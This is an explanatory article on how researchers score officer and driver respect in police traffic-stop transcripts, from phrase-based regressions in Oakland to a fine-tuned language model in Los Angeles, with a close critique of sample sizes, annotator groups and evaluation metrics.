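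The pattern was different for ratings of drivers. Police-affiliated annotators rated drivers 0.84 points higher, while the estimated difference for annotators with a history of arrest was only 0.17 points and could easily be due to chance.

Half a point is a large difference when most ratings are between 3 and 5. Golazizian and colleagues conclude that personal experience with the criminal justice system is the main influence on how annotators judge respect. They acknowledge that the direction of the difference is surprising, since people who have been arrested might be expected to rate the police more harshly.

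Two people are far too few to support so strong a conclusion. Their 190 ratings are good evidence of how those two people rate, but very weak evidence of how other people with arrest records would. If annotators' personal rating habits typically differed by 0.4 points and background had no effect at all, a group of two would still differ from a group of twenty by half a point or more about 9% of the time, compared with about 1% for a group of five.

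The regression should allow for this, so the two-person group would normally have a wider interval than the five-person group, but its interval for officers is slightly narrower. Police background may overlap with age or some other trait in the regression, which would make the police effect harder to estimate precisely. Or the regression may have underestimated how much individuals differ, which is easy to do with 27 people and would make both intervals too narrow.

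The police group is larger, but its result depends heavily on the adjustments. Before adjustment, police-affiliated annotators rated officers only 0.08 points higher than annotators with neither background did. They may have been given worse stops by chance, in which case raising the figure is correct. But the adjustments also reverse the order of the two groups in the ratings of drivers, moving annotators with a history of arrest from slightly above the police-affiliated annotators to well below them. A cleaner test would have several people from each group rate the same videos, so that differences between stops could not affect the comparison.

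A real group difference could also have other explanations. Someone with an arrest record who accepts a job inside police headquarters may think better of the police than most people with arrest records do. The police-affiliated group may include officers' relatives as well as former officers, and the two have quite different experiences of traffic stops. Golazizian and colleagues define the group as people with law enforcement experience, but their example prompt for the model includes the words "You or your family members are/were affiliated with law enforcement."

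The lack of a significant effect for race, age and gender is weak evidence too, because 27 people are too few to rule out moderate effects. In related work cited by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The same tendency could plausibly affect how people rate drivers.

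Other studies give some reason to doubt that groups matter more than individuals. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that language models usually predicted people's ratings of text better when they learned from each person's past ratings than from demographic descriptions alone, although it cites an earlier study with the opposite result. A Dallas study found no significant difference between the ratings of community members, police supervisors and academics.

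The Los Angeles data are good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the scores. They are weaker evidence about the effect of police background, and almost no evidence about people with arrest records in general.

### One standard or several

When annotators disagree, researchers can average their ratings into one standard or train a model to predict different people's views separately. The second approach is part of a movement called perspectivism. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, which considers differences between annotators but still produces one label, from a strong version, which keeps the full range of their opinions. The Los Angeles model is close to the strong version because its prompt specifies whose rating it should predict.

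Averaging is useful because it cancels out some personal quirks and applies the same standard to every officer. It also fits the Los Angeles team's survey of about 2,000 residents, in which respondents of all races described respectful and disrespectful officers in similar ways. In interviews, people differed mainly on why respect mattered. Black and Latino respondents more often saw it as a sign that a stop would not turn violent, while white respondents tended to see it as courtesy. If people largely share an idea of respect, using one standard doesn't seem unreasonable.

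But an average hides disagreement. The three annotators imagined earlier gave the brake-light stop a 2, a 3 and a 4, which average to 3. The officer would get the same score if all three had given it a 3, so he would never learn from the score that one of them thought he had been rude.

A simple average also gives more weight to groups that supply more ratings. In Los Angeles, annotators with neither background supplied 64% of the ratings, so the average mostly reflects their views. Giving the three groups equal weight would raise the average officer rating from 3.69 to 3.79, but two people would then determine a third of the result. Someone has to choose the weights, and that choice could determine whether an officer near a cutoff passes or fails.

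Keeping several perspectives avoids some of this. Graham and colleagues argue that tools for holding the government to account should reflect the views of the people it governs, and that a single "correct" answer has historically favoured the powerful. Separate predictions for each group could also improve officer training. An officer might learn that former police see his opening order as routine while other residents find it rude.

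Fully capturing the diversity of views requires far more annotators than the project had. Graham and colleagues say it would probably take hundreds rather than dozens. With too few annotators, a model's ratings can reflect a few people's tastes but be presented as a community's view. Golazizian and colleagues also warn that group labels may reinforce stereotypes, and stress that people within each group vary a lot.

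Some disagreement also comes from error, as *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out. If someone rated an officer low because they missed the explanation of the brake light, that rating is a mistake. Most videos have only one rating, so it is hard to tell such mistakes from differences in perspective.

Having several scores also leaves open the hardest question in a decision about an officer, which is whose judgment should count. Say a department reviews any stop rated below 3.5, and the model predicts that residents with neither background would rate a stop 3.2 while people with police experience would rate it 3.7. The supervisor must choose one score or combine the two, and combining them brings back the problem of choosing weights. A supervisor could also pick whichever score supports a decision already made.

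A written rule is another way to get a single standard. Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers should choose deliberately between asking annotators for their own views and asking them to apply one stated view. They had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, and measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.20 in the group giving personal opinions, 0.15 in the group with a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines.

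This suggests that much of the disagreement about respect would disappear if annotators had to follow detailed rules, but not that the rules would be good. Whoever writes them decides whose idea of respect prevails, and the data no longer show which annotators would have objected. But the rules are at least written down, so officers and residents can read and dispute them.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some people whether pictures or comments had certain features, such as a large dog or obscene language, and asked others whether the same items broke a rule against those features. The answers should have matched, but people were less likely to find a violation than to say that a forbidden feature was present. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and 15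 to 20 points for school meals and pets. Models trained on the answers about features found too many violations.

Nobody in that experiment judged police officers, and the gap was among the smallest for comments, which were the closest of the four cases to a transcript. Still, the Los Angeles annotators rated how respectful an officer was, not whether he had broken a rule or deserved discipline. USC Dornsife told the police commission that the aim was to describe patterns across stops, not to evaluate any single one. If a department treated every rating of 2 as misconduct, it might well judge officers more harshly than the annotators would have if asked directly about misconduct.

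A specific rule is easier to apply to an individual officer than a respect rating is. Since January 2024, for example, California law has required officers to state the reason for a stop before questioning the driver. Annotators would sometimes disagree about whether an officer complied, but much less often than about whether he was respectful. An officer accused of breaking the rule can also point to the moment in the recording where he gave the reason, which is much easier than proving that a different group of annotators would have given him a higher rating.

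## Respect models before large language models

Researchers first measured officer respect by computer in Oakland, California. The city had settled a lawsuit by 119 people, all but one of them Black, who accused a group of officers of beating people and planting drugs. The settlement required the police to collect data on their stops and analyse it by race. According to Scientific American, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt that they most wanted to know what happened after the cruiser lights came on. The department had footage of this, but nobody there had thought of using it to study the stops.

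### People rate a sample

In *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2017) studied 981 stops of Black and white drivers from April 2014. Professional transcribers typed up the recordings and marked who was speaking, which avoided most of the errors of automatic transcription. The transcripts contain 36,738 officer utterances, each a turn of one or more sentences.

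Seventy people rated 414 of these utterances, with ten people rating each one. They read what the officer said and what the driver had said just before, then rated on four-point scales how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was. Nobody told them the driver's race.

The four ratings other than formality mostly rose and fell together, so the team combined all five ratings into one Respect score in which those four count most. A second score measured formality. Both scores are standardised, so 0 is average and a typical utterance is about 1 point away from it.

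The average of the ten people's ratings had good reliability, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.73 to 0.91. By the usual conversion formula, those values imply a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.5 between any two people's ratings. Individuals disagreed a lot, as they did in Los Angeles, but an average of ten ratings is a much more reliable target for a model than the single rating that most Los Angeles videos have.

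The raters were Stanford undergraduates (Voigt, *Computing Social Meaning*). In a critique for a reading group, *Language from policy body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect*, Zhang (2019) points out that this matters if different people hear respect differently. The Stanford team later repeated the rating study with a larger, racially diverse group. These raters also found officers more respectful to white drivers, whatever the rater's own race (Jurafsky, 2018, *Does This Vehicle Belong to You?*).

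### Turning phrases into a score

Voigt and colleagues used linguistic theories of politeness to choose what the software should look for. Speakers can soften a demand by apologising, saying "please" or hedging. They can also show that they value the other person, for example with a greeting, a formal title, reassurance ("no big deal") or concern for their safety. The team turned these ideas into 32 features that software can find with word lists, text patterns and grammatical analysis. Some features, such as informal titles ("bro", "my man"), lower the score. Scientific American reports that using a driver's first name also lowered it.

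A linear regression then estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the human ratings:

respect score = starting level + sum of (weight × logarithm of the feature's count)

The logarithm makes repetition count for less. A common version adds 1 to the count before taking the logarithm, so a feature that appears once counts as about 0.7 and one that appears twice as about 1.1. The example below uses invented weights to show how such a model might score the last thing the officer said in the brake-light stop: "Get that fixed when you can. You're free to go. Drive safe."

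| Feature | Weight | Contribution (weight × 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Command: "Get that fixed" | −0.3 | −0.21 |
| Giving a choice: "when you can" | +0.3 | +0.21 |
| Concern for safety: "Drive safe" | +1.0 | +0.70 |
| Starting level | | −0.20 |
| **Score** | | **+0.50** |

The officer's farewell is therefore more respectful than average. "You're free to go" doesn't affect the score because it matches none of these features. In Voigt's slides, the real model scored "There you go, ma'am. Drive safe, please." at 1.21 and "So let me see that registration stuff, bro." at −1.03.

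The model explained about a quarter of the variation in the averaged human ratings (adjusted R² of 0.258). Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight, was 0.840, compared with 0.842 for one human rater against the others. From this, Voigt and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with the average person about as well as people agree with each other.

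That is an easy standard to meet, because individual raters agreed only weakly. On a standardised scale, a model that gave every utterance the average score would have an error of about 1, so the model's error of 0.84 is a modest improvement. Zhang notes that the team also tried more flexible algorithms on the same features and got no better results. This suggests that the features, or the small number of rated utterances, limited the model's accuracy more than the use of a simple regression did.

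### The racial gap

Voigt and colleagues used the model to score all 36,738 utterances, then ran a second regression to compare the scores by the driver's race. The regression controlled for the driver's age and gender, the officer's race, whether there was a search, and whether the stop ended in a warning, citation or arrest. It also accounted for similarities between utterances from the same stop or officer.

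Officers spoke more respectfully to white drivers than to Black drivers. The coefficient for white drivers was 0.05 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.08), compared with −0.08 for stops that involved a search. The difference is small for any one utterance but more noticeable at the extremes. White drivers were 57% more likely to hear an utterance from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth.

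The team tested several other explanations:

- **Seriousness of the offence:** Oakland officers rated each offence from 1 to 4. Jurafsky reports that Black drivers' offences were slightly less serious on average (2.17 against 2.38), and taking severity into account did not remove the gap.
- **Searches and arrests:** the gap remained in the 781 stops that had neither.
- **A few bad officers:** among the 90 officers who stopped both Black and white drivers, the differences formed a rough bell curve, so a handful of extreme officers did not produce the result.
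- **The driver's behaviour:** the gap was already there in the first 5% of the stop, before most drivers had said much.

Zhang raises a subtler problem. The outcome of a stop comes after much of the conversation and may partly result from it. Suppose officers ticket Black drivers for trivial offences but ticket white drivers only for serious ones. Comparing ticketed drivers would then compare different kinds of stops, which could enlarge the gap or hide it. Dropping stops with searches or arrests doesn't solve this, since those are outcomes too.

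However, the human ratings showed a gap without any adjustment for outcome, with utterances to Black drivers rated 0.23 points lower for respect on the four-point scale. So the disparity in Oakland was very probably real, at least as these raters judged respect, though Voigt and colleagues say its causes are less clear. The data also cover only one department in one month. The City of Oakland's *Stanford University Releases Results of Groundbreaking Analysis of Oakland Police* (2017) stressed that the footage came from just before the department began procedural justice training in May 2014.

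### Why a loose fit can still give a good average

A model that explains only a quarter of the variation in ratings can still give a trustworthy department-wide result, because random errors mostly cancel in a large average, as in the earlier example of 900 stops. Related errors, such as those caused by an odd phrase an officer repeats throughout a stop, cancel less completely, but the average is still far more precise than any single score.

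Errors that differ by race do not cancel:

measured gap = gap in human ratings + (average error for white drivers − average error for Black drivers)

If the model scores everyone 0.3 points too low, the errors cancel and the measured gap is still right. But suppose "bro" is often friendly, officers say it more often to Black drivers, and the model always scores it as disrespectful. Black drivers' scores would then be too low on average, and more footage would not fix this. When the measured gap is as small as Oakland's, even a small error of this kind would matter.

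Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) state the assumption formally in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. A regression on a model's labels is valid only if the labeling errors are random and average zero at every value of the explanatory variables, which here include the driver's race. They say errors rarely meet this condition in practice. In their simulation, with labels that were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

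Their remedy works like the earlier correction for transcription errors, except that people label a random sample of documents and researchers use those labels to correct a whole regression. It works even if the model is badly biased, as long as researchers know each document's chance of being selected for labeling and every document has some chance.

The 414 Oakland utterances don't meet that condition. The team chose them only from exchanges with at least 15 words, including at least five from the officer. By Jurafsky's word count, officer utterances averaged only about nine words, so many of the short remarks the model scored could not have been in the sample that people rated.

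The human ratings are still a useful check on the direction of the gap, but they are much less precise. Their gap on the combined Respect score was 0.17, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.33. The model narrows the uncertainty by adding tens of thousands of utterances, but only if its errors are unrelated to race.

### The first 45 words

The Stanford group next looked at specific things officers do with words, such as giving an order or a reason. *Escalated police stops of Black men are linguistically and psychologically distinct* (Rho, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) covers 577 stops of Black drivers in an unnamed, medium-sized city. In 81 of them, officers searched, handcuffed or arrested the driver, which the study calls escalation. Almost all the drivers whose stops escalated in the city that month were Black, so the study couldn't compare drivers by race.

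Two research assistants coded the officer's first 45 words to each driver, which took about 27 seconds to say on average. The team left out nine stops in which those words revealed the outcome, for example by mentioning an arrest.

| In the first 45 words | Escalated stops | Other stops |
|---|---|---|
| Officer opened with an order | 22% | 8% |
| Officer gave no reason for the stop | 38% | 15% |

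Each order was associated with 29% higher odds of escalation, and giving a reason was associated with roughly half the odds, after controlling for officer traits, the driver's gender and local crime rates.

The team also trained DeBERTa, a smaller and older kind of language model, to predict escalation from the same 45 words. Unlike the Oakland regression, it learned from the full wording rather than a list of features. It was right 70.8% of the time on a test set in which half the stops had escalated. It would be a poor way to flag stops in practice, though Stanford calls this kind of prediction strikingly accurate. Only 14% of the stops in the study escalated, so if the model were equally accurate on stops that escalated and stops that didn't, only about 28% of those it flagged would escalate.

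The team played clips of these openings, with the driver's words masked, to 188 Black men, who noticed the pattern too. They expected a search, handcuffing or arrest 85% of the time when the officer gave an order and no reason, compared with 37% when the officer gave a reason and no order.

None of this proves that a brusque opening causes escalation. The drivers don't seem to have provoked it, since none in the escalated stops refused an order or a question during the opening. About 200 officers made the stops, according to WNYC's *For Black drivers, a police officer's first 45 words are a portent*, so a few individuals don't account for the pattern. But an officer who already plans a search may well open with orders, and Rho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know what officers were thinking. If that is the main explanation, teaching officers to give the reason first would make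 stops less frightening but might not prevent many searches.

### Did training change what officers said?

Oakland used the 2017 results in a four-hour procedural justice course. One module taught officers to greet the driver, give the reason for the stop early, offer reassurance, express concern for safety, and use formal titles. *Leveraging body-worn camera footage to assess the effects of training* (Camp, Voigt and colleagues, 2024) compared 313 stops from the four weeks before each officer's training with 302 from the four weeks after. Word lists detected reassurance, concern for safety and titles. People coded greetings and reasons, because officers phrase these in too many ways for a word list to catch.

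The average number of habits per stop rose from about 3 to 3.4. The odds ratios below compare stops after training with stops before it, so 1 means no change.

| Habit | Odds ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for safety | 1.81 | 1.13–2.90 |
| Explicit reason | 1.60 | 0.98–2.60 |
| Reassurance | 1.47 | 1.02–2.13 |
| Greeting | 1.16 | 0.73–1.84 |
| Only formal titles | 1.06 | 0.69–1.64 |

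This is encouraging but not strong evidence that the training worked. The study had no untrained comparison group. Of the 122 officers, 68 appeared only before or only after their training, so some of the change may come from having different officers in the two samples. When Camp and colleagues compared officers only with themselves, the estimated increase was about half as large and not statistically significant (0.14, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.31). Only 54 officers appeared both before and after training, so that test could easily have missed a real effect.

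The course may also have taught officers to use the phrases the study counted without making them more respectful. The reassurance list had the lowest F1 score against human coders, 0.75, partly because it missed phrases like "I hear you". If officers who used to say that switched to "no problem" after the course, measured reassurance would rise even though drivers received no more of it. However, officers also became more likely to ask whether the driver had questions, which was not one of the five habits. It is unknown whether any of this changed how drivers felt, because the study did not ask them.

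In the most awkward result, officers seemed slightly less likely to use only formal titles with Black drivers after training, though the change could be due to chance. Some officers said they used informal titles to build rapport with Black drivers. Camp and colleagues accept that "bro" may be friendly or condescending depending on who says it, when, and whether the driver talks the same way.

### What a list of phrases misses

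That dispute was possible because informal titles are a named feature in the model. An officer who disagrees with the weight on "bro" can point to it, and a researcher can remove it and see what changes. Voigt and colleagues similarly removed features meant to capture officer anxiety, such as stumbling over words, and their results held. Stanford NLP's *PNAS 2017 Replication Code and Data* provides the code and anonymised data. It leaves out the transcripts for privacy reasons, so outsiders can rerun the analysis but can't check whether the software found the right phrases.

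An LLM has no such list, since none of its billions of weights is the weight for a particular word like "bro". It can write a rationale for its rating, but the rationale is more generated text, not a record of how the model reached the rating.

The phrase-based model is easy to inspect, but it doesn't account for context. In the brake-light stop, the officer's rudest line was "Ma'am, the documents," which he said over the driver's explanation. If a formal title has a weight of 0.4, the line scores 0.08 (−0.20 + 0.4 × 0.7), slightly better than average. The software has no feature for interrupting, and it may not detect the command because the line contains no verb.

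Averaging utterance scores also ignores the order of the utterances. An officer who explains the stop before asking for a license gets the same score as one who says the same things but explains it afterwards, though drivers may feel the difference. In preliminary results from Jurafsky, officers tended to give Black drivers the reason later than they gave it to white drivers, after asking for the license. Averaging can also hide one serious insult among many routine thank-yous.

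An LLM that is given the whole transcript, like the one built by Golazizian and colleagues, can in principle take account of all this. It could detect that the driver was mid-sentence, or that "Thank you very much, sir" followed an argument and was probably sarcastic. It may still miss sarcasm conveyed only by tone of voice. The published figures also don't show how much more accurate it is than the Oakland model, because it predicts one person's rating of a whole stop, while the Oakland model predicts ten people's average rating of a single utterance.

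The older method may be all a department needs for narrow questions. In the Oakland training study, the word list for formal titles had an F1 score of 0.99, so an LLM could hardly have done better.

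## How a language model is trained to rate a stop

The Los Angeles model rates a whole stop at once and predicts the rating a particular annotator would give. Golazizian and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first tested the model as released, then trained it on the human ratings, and finally trained it to prefer better rationales over worse ones.

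The same steps apply to the invented brake-light stop. Suppose the model has to predict the response of the annotator who gave the officer a 3. That annotator objected to the opening order and the interruption but gave the officer credit for the explanation and the polite ending.

### The prompt

The prompt begins by assigning the model an identity, which in the published example is "a Black female evaluator, age:28" with police ties. It then asks the model to rate the primary officer, who is labeled in the transcript, and to weigh emotion, professionalism, communication and context. The model gives its rating before its rationale. The instructions mention tone several times, although the model receives only the words.

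For our stop, the prompt might describe a 41-year-old white man with no police background or arrest record. To predict the rating of the colleague who gave the same stop a 2, the researchers would change that description but not the transcript.

Golazizian and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt on the untrained model:

- no information about the annotator;
- the annotator's group only;
- the group plus the annotator's race, age and gender;
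- all of that plus the apparent traits of the officer or driver being rated.

The third version gave better results than the others, so the researchers used it for training. The trained model's prompt therefore doesn't state the driver's race, though the transcript may contain hints.

### Scoring the untrained model

The team measured rating accuracy by mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the model's rating and the annotator's:

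MAE = sum of |model's rating − annotator's rating| ÷ number of ratings

The three invented annotators gave the brake-light stop a 2, a 3 and a 4. If the model predicts a 4 for all of them, it is off by 2, 1 and 0 points, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 1. Predicting a 3 for everyone would lower the MAE to 0.67. To get below that, the model has to predict different ratings for different people, which is why the prompt describes the annotator.

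An untrained model might give our stop a 5 and write that the officer was "calm, professional and friendly throughout". That rating is two points off the annotator's, and the rationale leaves out both of his complaints. Golazizian and colleagues found that untrained versions generally had larger rating errors and worse rationales than trained ones. For ratings of drivers by annotators with neither background, the fully trained version's error was 0.3 points lower than that of the best untrained version.

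That is a big improvement, given that most ratings are between 3 and 5. But some of it may have little to do with how well the model interprets police stops. An untrained model has no information about how generously these annotators rate, and it can reduce its error a lot just by learning which ratings are common.

### Fine-tuning on human ratings

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a specific task. Here, each example consists of a prompt, the annotator's rating and the annotator's rationale. The model predicts this answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model to make the human's answer more probable:

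loss = −sum of log(probability the model gave each token in the human's answer)

If the model gives "3" a 10% probability as the rating for our stop, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 60%, the token adds only 0.5.

The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Training this way needs far fewer computing resources.

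The loss is an imperfect fit for rating respect. The officer rationales average about 44 tokens and the rating is a single digit, so most of the loss concerns the wording of the explanation. The loss also treats the digits as unrelated words. If the annotator gave a 3, the loss is no higher when the model favours a 1 than when it favours a 4. Golazizian and colleagues partly made up for this by saving versions of the model during training and keeping the one with the lowest rating MAE on a separate validation set.

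The researchers used 80% of the conversations for training, 10% for validation and 10% for the final test. They kept all annotators' ratings of a conversation in the same part, so that the model was never tested on a conversation it had been trained on.

After fine-tuning, the model might give our stop a 4 and write, "The officer was friendly, explained the brake light and told the driver she was free to go." The rating is now off by only one point. The rationale mentions real events but still leaves out the opening order and the interruption.

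### Marking the rationale with a second model

A program can't judge a rationale by counting the words it shares with the annotator's. "He cut her off" and "he interrupted the driver" describe the same act in almost entirely different words. The team instead compared rationales using the respect rubric, which it based on its survey and interviews, police training materials and research on procedural justice. The version for officers has 35 elements:

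| Category | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 9 | Warmth, empathy, needless escalation, wasting the driver's time |
| Professionalism | 7 | Greeting, introduction, opening with an order, sarcasm |
| Communication | 13 | Explaining the stop, checking that the driver understood, interrupting |
| Context | 6 | Threats, hidden hands, shouting, a noisy setting |

The context elements describe circumstances that may explain why an annotator excused an officer's brusqueness or judged it more harshly. They don't count as respectful or disrespectful themselves. A separate rubric covers drivers.

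A second, larger language model, Llama 3 70B, acts as a judge. It reads a rationale and answers yes or no on whether the rationale mentions each element. Human annotators validated the judge, but its instructions are somewhat inconsistent. They first include both explicit and implied references to an element, then allow a yes only for explicit mentions. For example, our annotator wrote that the officer "let her go politely", and it isn't clear whether that should count as warmth.

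Suppose the judge marks four elements in his rationale: opening with an order, interrupting, explaining the stop, and making clear that the driver could leave. In the fine-tuned model's rationale it marks warmth, explaining the stop and making clear that the driver could leave. Two elements appear in both. The rubric score, F1, combines two fractions:

precision = shared elements ÷ elements in the model's rationale = 2/3

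recall = shared elements ÷ elements in the annotator's rationale = 2/4

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.57

Precision falls when the model mentions elements the annotator did not, and recall falls when it leaves out elements the annotator mentioned. An F1 of 1 means the two rationales mention the same elements.

The judge reads only the rationale, not the transcript. If the annotator and the model both wrote that the officer had introduced himself, the judge would count a match even if he never did. F1 therefore measures agreement with the annotator rather than how accurately the model describes the stop.

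The published figures probably also make the models look better than this calculation suggests. Golazizian and colleagues describe them as "macro" scores, which for yes-or-no answers usually means averaging the F1 for elements marked yes with the F1 for elements marked no. Most of the 35 elements are absent from any short rationale, so the second F1 is nearly always high. The fine-tuned model's rationale would score 0.76 by that method instead of 0.57, and the untrained model's would score 0.44 even though it shares no elements with the annotator's. If the team calculated its scores this way, the reported 65% is much less impressive than it sounds.

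### Learning from pairs of answers

Fine-tuning trains the model on good answers, while preference training uses two answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favour one of them. In the main version, the favoured answer contains the annotator's own rationale or a paraphrase of it. Another model wrote three paraphrases of each rationale without changing the rating.

The rejected answers came from the fine-tuned model or from a larger model that hadn't been fine-tuned. The researchers rejected a rationale if its precision or recall was below 0.5, or if it described the officer as warm or empathetic when the annotator hadn't. The last rule is meant to filter out the generic praise these models tend to add.

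The fine-tuned model's rationale for our stop has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of exactly 0.5, so it passes the first two tests. But it calls the officer friendly, which the annotator did not, so it becomes a rejected answer. One training pair might look like this:

- **Preferred:** "He opened with an order and cut her off, but he did explain the stop and let her go politely."
- **Rejected:** "The officer was friendly, explained the brake light and told the driver she was free to go."

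This process produced 10,612 pairs, but they contain no new human opinions. The whole dataset has 1,362 sets of ratings, about 1,090 of which would fall in the training portion. The rest of the variety in the pairs comes from paraphrases and different bad answers.

The team trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₊ ÷ r₊) − log(p₋ ÷ r₋)])

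Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model being trained gives the preferred and rejected answers. The probabilities r₊ and r₋ come from a fixed reference model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The team set β, which controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities, to 0.1.

The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. If neither probability has changed, the part in square brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the bracket is about 4.6 and the loss falls to 0.49. The comparison with the reference model helps keep the model from moving too far from what it already does well.

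When the text exceeds the training limit, the software is set to cut the beginning. For long stops, this could remove the officer's opening words and perhaps the description of the annotator. How often this happened depends on the limit, but the sampled stops lasted 15 minutes on average, so many transcripts must be long.

The researchers also tried pairs made only from human answers. To imitate the annotator who gave our stop a 3, the model would learn to prefer his answer over those of colleagues who gave it a 2 and a 4. This method uses real disagreement, but it only works for stops with several raters. It also treats every other annotator's answer as wrong for this annotator, even if both gave the same rating for similar reasons.

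After training on the rubric-based pairs, the model might still give our stop a 4 but now write, "He began by demanding her documents, but he explained the brake light and told her she was free to go."

| Stage | Rating | Elements in the rationale | Rating error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 3 | Order, interrupting, explanation, free to leave | – | – |
| Untrained model | 5 | Warmth, professional language, composure | 2 | 0 |
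| After fine-tuning | 4 | Warmth, explanation, free to leave | 1 | 0.57 |
| After preference training | 4 | Order, explanation, free to leave | 1 | 0.86 |

In this example preference training improves the explanation and leaves the rating where it was, which is roughly what happened in Los Angeles.

### Results by annotator group

Across all annotators, preference training with the rubric raised the F1 of officer rationales from 65.3% to 67.4% and of driver rationales from 68.1% to 69.9%. Golazizian and colleagues describe the rating error as on par with that of fine-tuning alone. Preference training without fine-tuning first did not consistently improve results.

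These are the results for officers:

| Annotators | MAE, fine-tuned | MAE, after preference training | F1, fine-tuned | F1, after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-affiliated | 0.74 | 0.70 | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| Neither background | 0.57 | 0.64 | 64.0% | 66.4% |
| Arrested or incarcerated | 0.35 | Above 0.35 | 78.0% | 80.4% |

The model seems to predict ratings best for annotators with a history of arrest or incarceration and worst for police-affiliated annotators. For annotators with neither background, the largest group, preference training improved the rationales but made the predicted ratings less accurate. A department that wanted only the ratings might do better to stop training after fine-tuning.

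These figures come from a small test, which used a tenth of the 1,362 sets of ratings, or about 136. If each group had the same share of the test as of the whole dataset, about 30 sets came from police-affiliated annotators, 19 from the two people with a history of arrest or incarceration, and 87 from annotators with neither background.

With so few ratings, a single prediction can change a group's result. The police-affiliated MAE fell from 0.74 before preference training to 0.704 after it. Across 27 test ratings, total errors of 20 and 19 points would produce those figures, so the whole improvement may come from one prediction that moved one point closer to the actual rating.

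The gain in rationale F1 is also uncertain. If the change in F1 had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across rationales, the average change over 136 rationales would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points, more than the reported gain of 2.1. F1 rose for all three groups, which is mildly reassuring. But the team used one random seed, and the model picks its words partly at random, so another run would give somewhat different numbers.

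The rationale scores have a further problem, because the same Llama judge that helped select the training pairs also graded the final rationales. The model may have learned to name rubric elements in words that this judge recognises, without explaining the annotator's view any better. A better test would be to ask people to compare rationales from before and after preference training, without telling them which were which.

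### Comparison with a constant guess

Whether an MAE of 0.35 is accurate depends on how much the ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a program that ignores the transcript and always guesses the average rating for the annotator's group will be off by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. A trained model's error should be clearly lower.

| Annotators | Standard deviation | Constant guess | Fine-tuned model | Reduction in error |
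|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-affiliated | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 7% |
| Neither background | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 8% |
| Arrested or incarcerated | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 30% |

Preference training increases the reduction to about 12% for police-affiliated annotators. For annotators with neither background, it raises the MAE to 0.64, which is slightly worse than the constant guess.

The 30% in the last row is probably too generous. Ratings are whole numbers, and the two annotators in this group gave officers an average of 4.07, so the obvious constant guess is 4. Every error from that guess is a whole number, and no whole number is larger than its square. The average error from always guessing 4 is therefore at most the average squared error, which is 0.63² + 0.07², or 0.40. By the same reasoning, at least 60% of the two annotators' ratings must have been exactly 4.

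So guessing the same rating every time would give an error of at most about 0.40, not 0.50, compared with the model's 0.35. Over roughly 20 test ratings, the model's advantage amounts to one point on one stop. The error for this group is low mostly because two people gave a lot of 4s.

Weighting the groups by their share of the ratings gives an overall officer MAE of about 0.58 for the fine-tuned model and 0.64 for the constant guesses. This comparison is approximate, because the standard deviations come from the whole dataset and the test stops may have been easier or harder. With 136 ratings, it is hard to be confident that the model predicts officer ratings better than constant guesses, which don't use the transcript.

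The results for drivers are more encouraging. For police-affiliated annotators, the best version had an MAE of 0.46, compared with about 0.70 for a constant guess. For the two annotators with a history of arrest or incarceration, the MAE was 0.40, compared with at most 0.59 for a constant guess. These samples are just as small, but the gaps are much larger. Perhaps drivers' disrespect is easier to find in a transcript because it more often involves swearing or refusing to answer.

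In a side experiment, Golazizian and colleagues gave several language models the annotators' rationales, with any mention of the rating removed, and asked them to infer the rating. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an MAE of 0.40 for officers. The transcript model's MAE of about 0.58 is much closer to that of a constant guess than to 0.40.

Some uses also depend more on other measures than on MAE. A model with an MAE similar to a constant guess's might still rank the worst stops near the bottom, which would help someone choose footage to review. A constant guess can never pick out a disrespectful officer. But if the ratings followed a bell curve with the dataset's average and spread, only about 10 of the 136 test ratings would be a 1 or a 2, too few to show much about whether the model can identify those stops.

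### Predicting a group or a person

Splitting the data by conversation tests the model on new stops, but all the test ratings could come from annotators whose other ratings it was trained on. The prompt also gives the annotator's group, race, age and gender. These details may well identify a single person, since there are only 27 annotators and one group has only two.

*Beyond Demographics* fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings of texts by 2,614 people, covering qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding the raters' age, gender, race and education helped the model predict ratings by people it had trained on, but made almost no difference for people it had not. The predictions improved mainly for people with an unusual combination of traits, which suggests that the model used the descriptions to identify individual raters.

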